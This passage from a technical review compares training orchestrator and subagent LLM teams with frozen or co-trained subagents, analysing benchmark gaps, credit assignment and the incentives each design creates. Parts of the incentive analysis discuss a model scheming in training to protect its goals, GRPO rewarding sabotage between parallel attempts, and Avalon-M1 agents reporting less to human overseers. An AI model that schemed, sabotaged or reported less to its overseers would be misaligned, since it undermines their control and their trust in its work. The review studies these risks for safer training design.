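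The planner nevertheless did best with three comparisons, solving 54.9% of problems, against 53.8% with one and 53.2% with five. Han and colleagues think that one comparison gave too much credit for lucky outcomes, and that averaging over five blurred small but useful differences between pieces of reasoning. The evidence that three is best is weak, because the planner trained with three comparisons solved only 14 more of the 1,228 problems than the one trained with a single comparison, and 21 more than the one trained with five. That total also counts the 164 HumanEval problems twice, the second time with stricter tests. All three planners did better than the one trained on the executor's result alone.

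Repeating the comparison would measure the executor's quirks more accurately but can't remove a dependence on them, because every run uses the same executor.

Han and colleagues tested for overspecialisation in another way, by having the trained planner solve mathematics problems without the executor. With Qwen2.5-7B, it answered 70.2% correctly, compared with 65.6% for a planner trained only on the executor's result. The training evidently didn't produce reasoning useful only to the executor. But the planner and executor came from the same model family, so they may share many quirks. In a stronger test, Liu and colleagues replaced their frozen subagents with GPT-5-mini, and the orchestrator's score rose.

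The natural remedy is to train with several different subagents, because a trick that works with only one of them then earns less reward. Chen and colleagues, for example, train their orchestrator with subagents of three sizes. All three belong to one model family, so mixing families would be more demanding.

### The reward that freezing leaves sparse

Even when the subagents are frozen, the orchestrator gets only one score at the end of a long attempt. Early in training, that can be too little information for it to learn how to delegate, so Kimi's developers added rewards to discourage serial collapse and spurious parallelism.

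Ordinary attempts also make it hard to tell whether a particular delegation was worthwhile. Suppose an orchestrator delegates mainly after its own first search has failed, when continuing alone might succeed only 20% of the time. If attempts with delegation succeed 40% of the time and attempts without it 60%, delegation looks harmful even though it may have helped. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't solve this, because the attempts had already diverged before the decision. Zhang argues that developers can't recover the effect of such a decision from these records unless the orchestrator sometimes makes each choice from the same point, or they add further assumptions. Liu and colleagues compare the choices directly by rerunning attempts from a saved point, which takes more computing.

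Freezing the subagents also limits how quickly successes can become more common. In the team of eight, 39% of groups contain no success when each subagent is right 70% of the time. If co-training raised each subagent's accuracy to 85%, fewer than 1% of groups would contain no success, and the orchestrator would learn from nearly every task. With frozen subagents, the orchestrator has to achieve the same improvement by writing better briefs, duplicating work or dividing the task differently.

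## Head-to-head measurements of performance

The cleanest way to measure what subagent training adds is to train the same team twice from the same starting point, once with the subagents frozen and once with them learning too, and test both versions on the same tasks. Three published experiments come close to this, with conflicting results. Training the planner and subagents together did better in one, and training only the planner did better in another. In the third, the two methods scored within a point of each other until the researchers changed how they assigned credit. Other experiments test related choices, such as whether agents train together or separately.

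### Co-training against a subagent frozen late

*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested a search team in which an orchestrator could call a subagent several times. Each role had its own copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active at a time. The orchestrator had a tool for mathematical and logical reasoning, and the subagent could search the web and open pages.

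The researchers trained the orchestrator and subagent in two stages with M-GRPO, a method that computes advantages separately for each role. In the first stage, the team learned to format answers correctly by training on easy questions. The second stage used harder questions that the untrained team had rarely solved. The researchers ran this stage twice from the same first-stage checkpoint, once updating both networks and once freezing the subagent and updating only the orchestrator. They also trained a single agent that had all of the subagent's tools.

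In the second stage, the co-trained team earned the highest rewards, followed by the orchestrator-only team and then the single agent. Every 25 training steps, Hong and colleagues also tested the systems on GAIA and two other search benchmarks, XBench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA. Co-training stayed ahead of orchestrator-only training on all three. They plot the scores as curves, which show the order of the methods more clearly than the size of the gaps. Each point averages three test runs, which reduces the noise from testing but doesn't show how much the results would change if they repeated the training.

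The researchers compared co-training throughout with freezing the subagent in the second stage, after it had already had some training. Their result suggests that the subagent could still learn from the harder questions.

The co-trained subagent also learned from more than the team's result. If its output had a valid format, its reward was

0.1 × format + 0.4 × correct team answer + 0.5 × quality of the subtask's execution

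and otherwise it was zero. Another language model graded the quality. If that grade runs from 0 to 1, an excellent report in a failed attempt earns 0.6, while a worthless but well-formatted report in a successful attempt earns 0.5. A reward based only on the team's answer would rank them the other way round. Hong and colleagues call the balance between 0.4 and 0.5 crucial. In their view, more weight on the team's answer would make the gradients noisy, and more weight on the grade would let the subagent improve in ways that don't help the team. Their comparison therefore doesn't show whether co-training would have won with the outcome reward alone.

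The number of subagent calls varies between attempts, so the program keeps eight subagent trajectories per attempt, duplicating some at random if there are fewer and dropping some if there are more. An earlier version that did not fix the number of trajectories trained on older data and earned lower rewards.

The methods also used different amounts of computing power. The single agent trained on 32 Nvidia H800 chips, while the team had a second cluster of 32 for the subagent. Only co-training updated the subagent's weights.

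### Gated credit on BrowseComp

*From Delegation to Coordination* compares three kinds of reinforcement learning that start from the same supervised checkpoint and use the same questions. The model is Ling-3-Flash, which has 124 billion weights, 5.1 billion of them active at a time. Each update used 32 questions with four attempts at each, and the orchestrator could create up to 16 subagents per attempt. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, marked each final answer right or wrong.

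One run trained only the orchestrator. Another trained both roles on a shared network, giving every subagent the team's advantage. The third, called LEAD-RL, also trained both roles but filtered the advantage that each subagent inherited. To guide the filtering, DeepSeek V4 Pro labelled every report helpful, neutral or harmful. Its input was the question, the correct answer, the brief, the report and excerpts from the subagent's evidence, but not the team's final answer. The training program treated any helpful or harmful label with a stated confidence below 0.8 as neutral.

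If A is the team's advantage, a subagent receives

- max(A, 0) for a helpful report
- A for a neutral report
- min(A, 0) for a harmful report

The program then divides this by the number of subagents that still have a nonzero advantage, so that larger teams don't get larger updates. It multiplies the result by a weight that falls from 0.4 to 0.2 during training.

In the drug-maker example, shared credit gives +1 to the report with the misread table. If the judge labels that report harmful, the gate changes its credit to 0. An accurate, helpful report in the failed second attempt also gets 0 instead of −1.

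| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
| Orchestrator only | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
| Co-training, shared credit | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
| Co-training, gated credit | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

The subagents' reports got worse by the judge's standards with shared credit, as one would expect if training often reinforced bad reports and discouraged good ones. They improved with gated credit, and the team needed 42% fewer critical steps than the orchestrator-only team. However, the labels in this table come from the same rubric that guided the gated training, so they favour that method. Accuracy and critical steps depend less on that rubric.

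In practice, the gate rewards good reports, although the researchers describe it only as a filter on the team's reward. Suppose the four attempts have advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, and a certain style of report appears in all of them without affecting any result. Under shared credit, the style's average advantage is zero. If the judge rates the style as helpful, the gated advantages are +1, 0, 0 and +1, with an average of +0.5. A style rated as harmful averages −0.5. The gated team is therefore trained on assessments of each report by a judge with access to the correct answer, while the orchestrator-only team is trained only on the final result. The gated team's lead of 3.1 points could come from training the subagents, from this extra information or from both.

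The researchers recorded 35 updates for the orchestrator-only run, 34 for shared credit and 60 for gated credit, then chose a checkpoint from each using the same validation questions. After 30 updates, the two co-trained teams each answered about 55% of training questions correctly, but the gated team took 132 critical steps per question and the shared-credit team took 226. The orchestrator-only team answered 50% correctly and took 296 steps, though its accuracy had also started lower. These figures are rough because every batch had different questions, but they suggest that the gate had a clearer effect on efficiency than on accuracy.

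*Orchestra-o1* (2026), which describes a system for tasks that combine several media, also reports a weak result for orchestrator-only training. With Qwen3-8B as the orchestrator, plain GRPO on the orchestrator raised accuracy from 26.3% to 27.7%, slightly less than supervised fine-tuning achieved. Zhang calls orchestrator-only training the safest choice for credit assignment, but both results show that it can still produce little improvement.

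### How much 1,266 questions can show

The accuracy gaps on BrowseComp are small enough that chance matters. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions. If a team answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of p = 0.72 with n = 1,266 has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 1.8 points, and none of the gaps is as large as twice that, or about 3.6 points.

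This calculation is too strict, because the teams answered the same questions. If an easy set of questions raises every team's score, it doesn't change the differences much. What matters is how often two teams disagree, with one right and the other wrong. If they disagree on a fraction d of questions and their scores differ by δ, the standard error of the difference is

√((d − δ²)/n)

*From Delegation to Coordination* doesn't give the rate of disagreement. The last column below assumes 20%, about half of what independent answers would produce.

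| Comparison | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors, independent answers | Gap in standard errors, 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated credit over orchestrator only | 3.10 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Gated over shared credit | 2.49 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Supervised checkpoint over orchestrator only | 2.11 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Supervised checkpoint over shared credit | 1.50 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Gated credit over supervised checkpoint | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
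| Shared credit over orchestrator only | 0.61 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The results give some evidence that gated credit works better than the other two kinds of reinforcement learning. They don't establish that gated credit improved on the supervised checkpoint, or that the other methods made the model worse. They also don't show whether shared-credit co-training or orchestrator-only training performed better, which is the comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of which roles are trained.

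The number of questions is slightly uncertain because the researchers report using the full benchmark, but none of the four percentages corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,266. They may have left out some questions or averaged several test runs. The standard errors also exclude variation between training runs, and the researchers report only one run for each method.

### Planner-only training on websites

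*Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* reports the strongest result in favour of training one role. Its agents operate websites. At each step, a planner looks at a screenshot and writes a plan and the next subgoal, and an actor turns the subgoal into one action, such as a click. A memory manager supplies summaries of earlier successful attempts. This setup is a looser match to an orchestrator with subagents, because the actor only carries out single actions and doesn't investigate anything by itself.

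The researchers trained on 320 tasks from four websites, with eight attempts per task. Another model graded each attempt as a failure, a partial success or a full success, and every decision in the attempt received the same advantage. In separate runs, they trained the planner with the actor frozen, the actor with the planner frozen, and both roles on a shared network.

| Roles trained | Amazon | Google Maps | Coursera | Allrecipes | All four sites |
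|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner only | 68.3% | 58.5% | 38.1% | 28.9% | 48% |
| Actor only | 48.8% | 58.5% | 31.0% | 22.2% | 40% |
| Both, shared network | 48.8% | 58.5% | 42.9% | 13.3% | 40% |

The percentages are consistent with 41 to 45 test tasks per site, or 169 in total, and the last column uses those counts. Planner-only training would then have solved 81 tasks and joint training 68. This 7.7-point gap is 1.4 times its standard error if the answers are independent. Planner-only training solved eight more tasks on Amazon and seven more on Allrecipes, joint training solved two more on Coursera, and the methods tied on Google Maps.

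Scores on these tests can vary widely. In the same work, what appears to be the same untrained team scores 35.6% on Allrecipes in one table and 24.4% in another. The tests used live websites, which change, and allowed at most 15 steps per task.

*Planner Matters!* attributes the poor result of joint training to "role confusion", since one set of weights had to learn both long-term planning and precise actions. The researchers suggest that training separate networks with alternating updates might avoid the problem, but they lacked the computing resources to train two models. They don't state each role's model size in this comparison. If they used the sizes from their main results, 7 billion weights for the planner and 3 billion for the actor, then putting both roles on one network also changed the size of at least one role's model.

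The experiment therefore favours planner-only training over one form of co-training, in which both roles share a network and receive the same credit. It doesn't test the arrangement that worked for Hong and colleagues.

### Agents trained apart and then combined

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a much larger gap in *Stronger-MAS*. They trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B to find paths across a 10 × 10 grid. One agent wrote and ran code, and the other checked the output and chose the moves. An untrained single agent succeeded 5% of the time. Agents trained separately scored 11% and 14.5% individually and only 16% as a team, while a pair trained together scored 96%.

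Zhao and colleagues then swapped the roles of the two agents in the successful pair, and the score fell to 6%. The two networks had evidently learned different skills, but the high score didn't require this specialisation. In the main results, a single network trained in both roles also reached 96%, compared with 97% for separate networks.

The experiment that found a rise from 16% to 96% doesn't test whether freezing subagents hurts performance. Its separately trained agents had practised the whole task alone and never had to use a partner's messages, whereas an orchestrator trains with its frozen subagents from the beginning. A direct test would train the agent that chooses the moves and freeze the agent that writes the code, then do the reverse.

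The pair also had a more informative reward than a single score at the end. At each turn, an agent wrote four candidate outputs from the same context. The program scored each on the team's progress and the agent's own subtask, compared the four, and continued from the best. With plain GRPO instead, the team scored 82%.

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, found almost the opposite for a different kind of team. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on mathematics and programming. In one of their workflows, an orchestrator proposes a plan, three workers each write a complete solution, and a synthesizer writes the final answer. Training all the roles together always improved this workflow. Its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.1% to 55.5% when the model had 1.7 billion weights and a separate adapter for each type of role. But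 a model trained to answer alone, then placed in every role without team training, did as well or better.

The difference probably comes from the roles' tasks. Zeng's workers solve the same problem a single agent would, so training individually teaches them most of what they need. On the grid, one agent has to write code whose output the other can use, and neither can learn this by training individually.

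Another workflow in the same experiments, in which an evaluator can send a generator's answer back for another try, supports this explanation. When the two had separate adapters, the evaluator learned to return unfinished answers and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn. On mathematics, this was the only workflow that, at all three model sizes, beat the model trained alone and then placed in the same roles. It beat a single answer from that model by 7.6 to 8.6 points. Some of that lead came from having more room to write, since allowing the single agent a longer answer closed most of the gap for the two larger models.

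### The measurements together

| Source | Starting model | Training compared | A role frozen in training? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Both roles, orchestrator only, single agent | Yes, in the second stage | Both roles best, single agent worst |
| *From Delegation to Coordination* | Ling-3-Flash, after supervised training | Orchestrator only, shared credit, gated credit | Yes | 70.4%, 71.0%, 73.5% |
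| *Planner Matters!* | Probably Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the planner | Planner only, actor only, both on a shared network | Yes | 48%, 40%, 40% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Apart, together | No | 16%, 96% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6 to 4 billion weights | Alone, together | No | Alone as good or better in the orchestrator–worker team |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Trained together, then used in one role or both | No | Best in both roles |

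### Why the results disagree

One explanation is that different roles limited performance in the different teams. In the website experiments, the researchers enlarged one role's model at a time and fitted the success rate to the logarithm of the model's size. The slope was 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the actor and 5.6 for the memory manager. Once the planner has chosen a sensible subgoal, the actor may have little left to learn about clicking the right button. Search subagents do far more of their team's work. In the team that Xu and colleagues trained, the score for complete table rows rose from 8.4% to 15.3%, and this score depended more on the subagents' training than on the lead agent's. Training the subagents should help most when their own errors limit the team's performance.

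The studies also differ in whether the roles shared weights. Co-training did better in Hong and colleagues' study, where each role had its own network, and worse in *Planner Matters!*, where the roles shared one. But sharing doesn't always hurt performance, since Zhao and colleagues' smaller model scored 4.4 points higher with a shared network on one mathematics benchmark. On three programming benchmarks, the same model scored an average of 2.4 points higher with separate networks.

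Zeng and colleagues found that uneven token weighting can slow learning in a shared network, which developers could mistake for a conflict between roles. Many training programs give every output the same total weight, so each token of a 50-token verdict counts 100 times as much as one in a 5,000-token solution. In their shared networks, the roles with short outputs contributed more than an equal share of the gradient, and the roles that solved the problems learned slowly. Rebalancing the roles made the shared network learn as fast as separate adapters and reach the same peak. A similar imbalance might have contributed to the poor joint result on the websites, but nobody has tested this.

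Once rebalanced, the network could also lose accuracy after its peak, as the separate adapters could. In the separate-adapter setup, the three parallel workers shared one adapter, which the program updated once for each worker at every training step, and this adapter could drift. Combining the three updates into one delayed the decline. The ranking of two methods can therefore depend on when the developer stops training and which checkpoint they choose.

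The pattern of results best matches how the subagents received credit. In the three experiments that froze a role, co-training had a clear advantage only when the subagents' own work was also graded. That grading made up half the subagent's reward in M-GRPO and took the form of helpful and harmful labels in LEAD-RL. When both roles learned only from the team's result, co-training tied with orchestrator-only training on BrowseComp and did worse than planner-only training on the websites. Three experiments can't prove that grading made the difference, and they leave open an alternative that takes less compute, which is to train the subagents first on graded subtasks and then freeze them.

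A team's starting skill also limits how much it can gain from any training method. On the grid, Zhao and colleagues' untrained team of 1.7-billion-parameter models scored 10%, so training the models together could add more than 85 points. With 8-billion-parameter models, the untrained team already scored 71%, and training added at most 25 points. The BrowseComp team had already learned to delegate from supervised examples and started at 72.5%. Hong and colleagues chose questions that their untrained team usually failed. If frozen subagents are already competent, co-training has less room to improve them, and a badly assigned reward can do more damage.

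Researchers also differ in whether they compare methods at equal numbers of updates, equal numbers of attempts or equal amounts of computing, and this choice changes the comparison. Equal attempts mean roughly equal computing when generating text takes most of the time, as it did for Xu and colleagues. LEAD-RL's longer run had the advantage of more updates and more attempts.

Hardly anyone has repeated their training runs. Zeng and colleagues trained each of their 36 combinations of workflow, task, model size and weight sharing once, and treated differences under about two points as ties because scores varied by that much between checkpoints of a single run. By that standard, shared-credit co-training and orchestrator-only training tie on BrowseComp, and gated credit ties with the supervised checkpoint it started from.

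## Which instances' consequences each trained copy comes to weigh

Two training designs can reach the same score even if one trains every subagent on the team results that followed its reports and the other doesn't train the subagents at all. The two designs put very different pressures on the copies in the team, and developers can work out those pressures from the design before they run any training.

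### Tracing the reward

For any copy in the team, the method is as follows:

1. List which of its tokens enter the training loss, and which weights they move.
2. Write down the reward that sets the advantage of those tokens.
3. Trace every path by which different tokens could have changed that reward, including paths that run through other instances.

If another instance lies on one of these paths, training can favour outputs that allow for how that instance will behave. Direct pressure requires all three parts. A frozen subagent's report can decide the team's score, but the subagent is not updated. The reverse occurs in Avalon-M1, where Zarov and colleagues train each specialist on everything the team earned, including rewards from before the CEO hired that specialist. Nothing the specialist wrote could have changed those earlier rewards, so they add noise to its updates but don't push them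 in any consistent direction.

The tracing also needs an end point. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, defines one using the "incentivized episode". This is the span of time after an action beyond which a model could ignore all consequences without training directly penalising it. If a training run lasts from January to July, this span can't exceed six months, because no update ever responded to anything later. Carlsmith distinguishes this from the "intuitive episode", which is whatever unit developers find natural, such as one game of chess or one conversation.

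The natural unit for a subagent is its own context, which runs from the brief to the report. But if the subagent learns from the team's score, its incentivized episode lasts until the program scores the team. Attempts in Avalon-M1's training could last five hours, so a specialist that the CEO fired after twenty minutes might learn from rewards that arrived hours later.

### Drawing the paths

Carlsmith's definition covers time but leaves open which other instances carry the consequences. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a way to draw this. A causal influence diagram has nodes for an agent's decision, for the utility it maximises and for everything else that matters, with arrows from causes to effects. For one brief in the drug-maker example, the main path is

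brief → subagent's search → report → orchestrator's answer → score

Everitt and colleagues ask when an agent would use its decision to control some variable X. They say the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, giving X the value it would have had under some other decision would change the expected utility, with everything else still responding to the actual decision. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility.

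A missing path is therefore stronger evidence than a present one. If the diagram is right and has no path through X, there is no such incentive, whatever the numbers are. If it has one, we can conclude only that some set of numbers would create the incentive. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Because the theorem covers one decision at a time, a developer has to hold the other instances' current behaviour fixed and draw a separate diagram for each trained role.

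An instance that lies on a path is useful to the trained copy, but the trained copy may still give no weight to how much work that instance does. Kimi K2.5's limit on critical steps is an example. In the drug-maker example, the orchestrator could ask the subagent with the 6-step lookup for ten more steps of checking, and the count would stay at 22 because the longest lookup takes 20. The limit puts pressure on the orchestrator to shorten the slowest subagent's work, but not to reduce the work of the others.

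### The cases one by one

| Copy | Reward on its tokens | How its text can change that reward | Other instances on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with frozen subagents | Team score | Through briefs, and through its own use of the reports | Every subagent it calls |
| Frozen subagent | None | The path exists, but no update follows | None for training purposes |
| Live subagent with masked tokens | None | As above, though its weights move with the orchestrator's | None directly |
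| Co-trained subagent | Team score | Through the orchestrator's reading of its report and any later briefs | The orchestrator, and subagents called later |
| Co-trained parallel siblings that can't communicate | Team score | Only through the orchestrator's use of all their reports | The orchestrator |
| Subagent trained only on a grade for its report | The grade | Through the grader's reading | The grader |
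| Avalon-M1 specialist | Team's total reward | Through messages, shared files and its readable working record | Any teammate |

Training pushes the orchestrator to weigh more distant consequences than any other role does. It learns to predict what a subagent will do with a brief and to word the brief so that the result is useful. Early in Kimi's training, it received a bonus when subagents finished their subtasks, as well as a reward for the right answer.

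A frozen subagent keeps the habits its earlier training gave it, which may already include some regard for its readers. *Kimi K2.5* describes general reinforcement learning in which reward models graded open-ended answers on qualities such as helpfulness and an appropriate level of detail, and another reward favoured using fewer tokens. A checkpoint from partway through that training would bring those habits to its work as a subagent, and the team's results would not change them.

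Events that a co-trained subagent never observes influence what it learns. In the drug-maker example, suppose one subagent finishes early and mentions that its company counts acquired research projects as research spending. The orchestrator can then warn the subagents it calls later, so that all the ratios are comparable. The note doesn't improve the first subagent's own figure, which was already correct. Training on the team's score still favours writing such notes, because attempts that include them succeed more often.

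Everitt and colleagues distinguish variables that would be useful for an agent to control from variables it can influence. If two sibling subagents run at the same time and can't communicate, controlling the other's search would be useful to each, but neither can influence it. Each can influence how much the orchestrator relies on the other's report.

Suppose two subagents look up the same figure. The first has found nothing firm and could guess, with a 50% chance of being right. The second is right 80% of the time but reports cautiously. If the orchestrator uses whichever report sounds more confident, the team has a 50% chance of being right when the first subagent guesses confidently and an 80% chance when it admits uncertainty. Training on the team's score therefore favours admitting uncertainty. For the same subagent with the same role and information, a grader that scored each report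 only for containing the right figure would favour the guess, since admitting uncertainty would earn nothing.

### Cutting or adding paths

Everitt and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to redesign a system that recommends posts. If the system earns reward for clicks, it has an incentive to change users' opinions so that they click more predictably. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original preferences. Changing a user's opinions would then not affect the reward.

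Similarly, if the grade for a subagent's report depends only on the brief, the report and the evidence, the orchestrator's later use of the report doesn't affect the grade. M-GRPO determines half of the subagent's reward this way, while the rest still depends on the team's answer.

Under the gate in *From Delegation to Coordination*, a subagent whose report is labelled helpful can still earn credit from the team's success, but it isn't penalised when the report is so badly organised that the orchestrator misses the point. The gate also makes the subagent's credit depend on a judge's label, and the judge sees at most 6,000 characters of a report and 8,000 of its evidence. A claim outside those limits can mislead the orchestrator without affecting the label.

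This design also shows why the strength of a pressure has to be calculated separately. A diagram would show similar paths from the orchestrator and the subagents to the team's score, but when ten subagents share a team advantage of 1 and the weight on their credit is at its final value of 0.2, the orchestrator gets 1 and each ungated subagent gets 0.02.

Group comparisons can also train a copy to weigh its effects on other attempts at the same task, which a developer may overlook, because an attempt's advantage depends on how the others scored. The four attempts in the drug-maker example had rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, which gave the first an advantage of +1. If the first team had caused the fourth to fail, the rewards would have been 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the first attempt's advantage would have risen to +1.73. GRPO would therefore reinforce sabotage between attempts if they could affect each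 other. Zarov and colleagues prevent most such interference by running each session's code in a separate sandbox. Attempts could still interfere with each other if they posted to the same live website or wrote to a memory that other attempts read.

### One set of weights in several roles

Sharing weights changes what an update does, but it doesn't add anyone else's interests to the reward. For example, in Carlsmith's prisoner's dilemma, each day an agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. A variant has two copies of one network acting at the same moment, each choosing between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 to the other.

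| Reward on each copy's choice | Effect of giving instead of taking | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| The copy's own points | −1 | Taking |
| The two copies' total | −1 + 10 = +9 | Giving |

The payoff table is the same whether the copies have separate networks or share one. If both always take, each gets 1 point, and if both always give, each gets 10. Yet when the copies share a network and each is rewarded for its own points, every update moves both towards taking. This is because the program multiplies the gradient of each copy's choice by that copy's points and leaves out the partner's points, where the benefit of giving shows up. Sharing the reward, rather than the network, makes training favour giving.

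When every role is rewarded with the team's score and every role's tokens are in the loss, the gradients add up to the gradient of the team's expected score with all copies changing together. In the example, the slope is 9 for changing either copy alone and 18 for changing both. The copies draw their tokens separately, so neither's choice causes the other's. They change together only afterwards, when training updates their shared weights.

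If only the orchestrator's tokens are in the loss, any change in how the same network behaves as a subagent is a side effect. The new weights might make a subagent consider what the whole team needs, beyond its own subtask, or try to delegate that subtask, and we can't tell from the reward formula which will happen.

Training on one kind of task can improve performance on another. *Kimi K2.5* reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with images also raised the model's scores on text-only tests, from 84.7% to 86.4% on MMLU-Pro, 84.3% to 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond and 56.7% to 58.9% on LongBench v2. The Kimi team suggests that the image tasks made the model better at extracting structured information. This is only an analogy for transfer between roles, because the image and text tasks both reward correct answers, while an orchestrator and a subagent have different jobs. A skill can also carry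 over without changing what the model takes into account.

### Effects on a partner's later learning

A brief can affect the current attempt, and it can also affect what the subagents learn from that attempt. Ordinary policy gradients give credit only for the first effect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, describe a method, LOLA, that adds credit for the second. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two agents and V₁ and V₂ their expected rewards. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in proportion to

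∇₁V₁

where ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁. This treats the other agent as fixed. LOLA assumes that the other agent is about to take an ordinary learning step of size η and changes θ₁ in proportion to

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The added term measures how changing θ₁ would alter the other agent's step and how much that would benefit the first agent.

Foerster and colleagues tested this on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting, while two LOLA learners learned tit-for-tat, in which each copies the other's last move. This makes cooperation worthwhile for both.

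In a team with one shared reward, V₁ and V₂ are the same function J, and the added term becomes the gradient of ½η|∇₂J|². This term favours orchestrator behaviour that makes the subagents' gradient larger, which usually means they learn faster. Training with it would therefore push the orchestrator towards writing briefs that help the subagents learn.

In the earlier example of two reporting conventions, when the orchestrator used the better convention, B, 60% of the time and the subagents used it 20% of the time, the orchestrator's slope was −0.24 and the subagents' was +0.28. With a look-ahead step of η = 1, LOLA adds 0.28 × 1.3 = 0.36, which raises the orchestrator's slope to +0.12. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) distinguishes influencing the partner's step in this way from anticipating it. Anticipating the step would add another 0.36 here. But η =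 1 is a very large step, which would take the subagents from 20% to 48% in one update. At η = 0.1, LOLA's slope is −0.20 and the orchestrator still moves away from B.

According to *COLA* (2022), LOLA's prediction is inconsistent when the partner is also a LOLA learner, because each assumes the other is an ordinary learner. Agents then act as if they could shape their partners without adapting in return. LOLA's added term can also be nonzero at a stable fixed point, where learning should stop.

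GRPO and the other updates described so far contain no such term. Training therefore pushes a co-trained orchestrator to work well with the subagents as they are, but doesn't reward it for helping them improve or for keeping them dependent on detailed briefs. In the table of cases, then, "the team's score" means the score of the attempt in which the copy wrote its text.

### Incentives that the algorithm hides

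The pressure may still exist even when the update has no term for it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines an incentive as present if a behaviour would raise performance, and as hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour even with ample capacity and experience. Changing the training algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same.

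They tested this with an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. The agent was supposed to consider only the current round, so the intended behaviour was to defect. When trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, it defected almost every time. Carlsmith compares this to causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes. An update can reinforce a good choice within a round, but it doesn't credit the earlier choice that made the round favourable.

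Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each learner's own updates still ignored the future. Agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, also cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, without any outer loop. An agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so its current reward tends to include the benefit of cooperating in the previous round. Q-learning attributes that benefit to the current choice.

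The same thing could happen in a team if a batch mixed text from different versions of the weights. In the example of two copies that earn only their own points, half the attempts might come from a version that gives 90% of the time and half from one that gives 10% of the time. Within either version, taking earns 1 point more than giving. But in the pooled batch, a copy that gives usually has a partner that also gives and averages 8.2 points, while a copy that takes averages 2.8. An update that ignored the difference between versions would therefore favour giving. Weighting each choice by its current probability divided by its probability under the version that made it removes the correlation between a copy's choice and its partner's, except where clipping limits that ratio. Successive versions in a real run also differ far less than these two, so the effect is probably small.

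Outer loops are more common in practice. Developers choose checkpoints and settings by how well the team performs, and some might test a new checkpoint as a subagent before copying it into that role. That test selects for weights that work well in both roles, even if every update used only the orchestrator's tokens. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to often be much weaker than gradient descent. Choosing one of eight checkpoints supplies at most three bits of information, while the updates draw on hundreds or thousands of scored attempts.

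Krueger and colleagues also tested context swapping as a remedy. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the learner doesn't benefit from its own earlier choices. This reduced cooperation to nearly the baseline in most of their simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender. The tracing method therefore has to include the developers' selection procedure as well as the loss.

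### Pressure and motive

Even a complete trace shows only what training rewards, and different goals can earn the same reward. In Carlsmith's example, training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. If coins are the only gold objects in training, "get gold coins" and "get anything gold" score equally well. The goal's time horizon can generalise in the same way, so a model rewarded for getting coins within ten minutes could learn the goal of getting coins over all time. Training may also leave what Carlsmith calls slack, or room for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward.

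A co-trained subagent that learns to write accurate, usable reports could have acquired at least four aims: a good result for the team, a high score for itself, good work for its own sake, or satisfying whoever wrote the brief. In the drug-maker example, any of the four would lead it to state the units. They would no longer all lead to the same report if the subagent learned that the stored answer rests on an outdated annual report. It would score well by giving the old figure, but good work would require the corrected one. It is unclear which figure would serve the team, because the graded result now differs from the result the user needs.

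Developers can put such cases into training and reward the behaviour they want. Carlsmith thinks this works best before a model understands that it is in training. Once it does understand, a model with some other aim might choose the rewarded behaviour to keep that aim from being trained away.

Avalon-M1 shows how hard it is to infer a motive, such as concern for others, from behaviour. During training, the share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%. But Zarov and colleagues also had checkpoints play a stag hunt, in which eight agents each choose between a guaranteed payoff and a larger one that requires at least six of them to cooperate. The share choosing to cooperate fell from 98% to 56%.

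This doesn't show that the agents had become selfish, because an agent that expects too few partners does better for the group, as well as for itself, by taking the guaranteed payoff. The agents increasingly cited the safety of that payoff in their reasoning, but their use of explicitly self-interested language did not increase. One possible cause is that the training objective deliberately penalised risk in some long-term environments, such as those about building wealth. Zarov and colleagues did not test this explanation or isolate the cause of the model's reduced reporting to human overseers.

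### Whether freezing narrows the subagents' concerns

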